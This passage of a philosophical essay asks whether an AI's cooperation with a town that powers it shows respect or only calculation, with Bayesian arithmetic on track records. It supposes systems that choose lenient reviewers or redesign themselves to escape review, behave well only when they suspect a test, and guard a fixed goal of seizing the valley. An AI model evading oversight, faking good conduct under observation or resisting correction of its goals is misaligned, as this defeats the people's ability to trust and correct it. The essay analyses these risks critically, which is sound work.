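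Constitutive dependence would avoid these problems if a machine had it. Habermas's reply to the silent sceptic relies on something like it in humans, and Peirce thought that even logic needs a community, but neither gives a reason to think that a machine would lose the ability to reason if it lost contact with people. Bertea suggests repairing Alexy's argument with Christine Korsgaard's idea that the norms of practical reason are part of what it is to be an agent and don't rest on any interest that agents happen to have. If that works, the norms would bind the system even when it had nothing to gain from arguing. But the system's agency would then depend on certain norms, not on the farmer or any other human. The repair also faces Enoch's question of why anything should care about being an agent in that sense.

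Engineers could try to create the dependence on purpose, for instance by building a system that stopped working unless people regularly reviewed its reasoning. The system would then have a motive to keep some reviewers, but also to choose lenient ones or to redesign itself so that it no longer needed them.

### After the dependence ends

Suppose the system has kept every agreement with the town for twenty years. People would naturally start to trust it, but its record is only weak evidence that it respects them, because a system that merely needed their electricity would have kept the agreements too.

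Say that the townspeople began by thinking it equally likely that the system respected them and that it was only calculating. A respectful system keeps its agreements in any given year with a probability of 99%, and a calculating one, while it depends on the town, with a probability of 98%. After twenty good years, the odds in favour of respect have gone from 1 to

(0.99 ÷ 0.98)²⁰ ≈ 1.23,

which means a probability of about 55%. Twenty years of good behaviour have added five percentage points.

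One year in which the system could safely have cheated would be more informative. If a respectful system would keep the agreement in such a year with a probability of 95%, and a calculating one with a probability of 30%, a single kept agreement raises the townspeople's estimate from 50% to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%.

However, the calculating system must really believe it could get away with cheating. If it suspects the town staged the opportunity as a test, it will behave well, and the town will again learn very little.

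Dependence could also change what a system wants, not just what it does. Carlsmith points out that people came to value kindness for its own sake partly because it helped those who practised it under certain social and evolutionary conditions. Many people are now kind to strangers who can do nothing for them. If developers trained a system over a long period in which treating people well really was the best policy, it might similarly end up caring about people directly.

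This is possible, but it concerns a system whose goals are still forming. A system whose final goal was already set on having the valley would normally protect that goal, so it would have no reason to let twenty years of politeness change it. The history Carlsmith describes also didn't make humans reliably kind to those they overpowered, as Hume's example of the Europeans shows.

Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat everyone well and make the rest of society richer, while gradually becoming more powerful than all the other groups combined. He says it is natural to wonder whether their good conduct would lapse once they were dominant. He assumes it wouldn't, so that he can ask whether it would still be bad if most of the future's resources went into paperclips. He thinks it would be a catastrophic waste. The town can't assume good conduct, because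 the townspeople need to find out whether it would continue.

The townspeople can make better use of the years in which the system needs them by bargaining with it than by watching how it behaves. Carlsmith thinks there may be crucial stages at which humans and AIs have comparable power, and he is interested in plans that would give AIs with different values an incentive, in advance, to work with people. The town might offer the system secure title to some other land if the system accepts a power supply that it can't replace without the town's consent. The system could have good reason to accept while its payoff without the town is still 1, but the town has much less to offer once the system can get 3 on its own.
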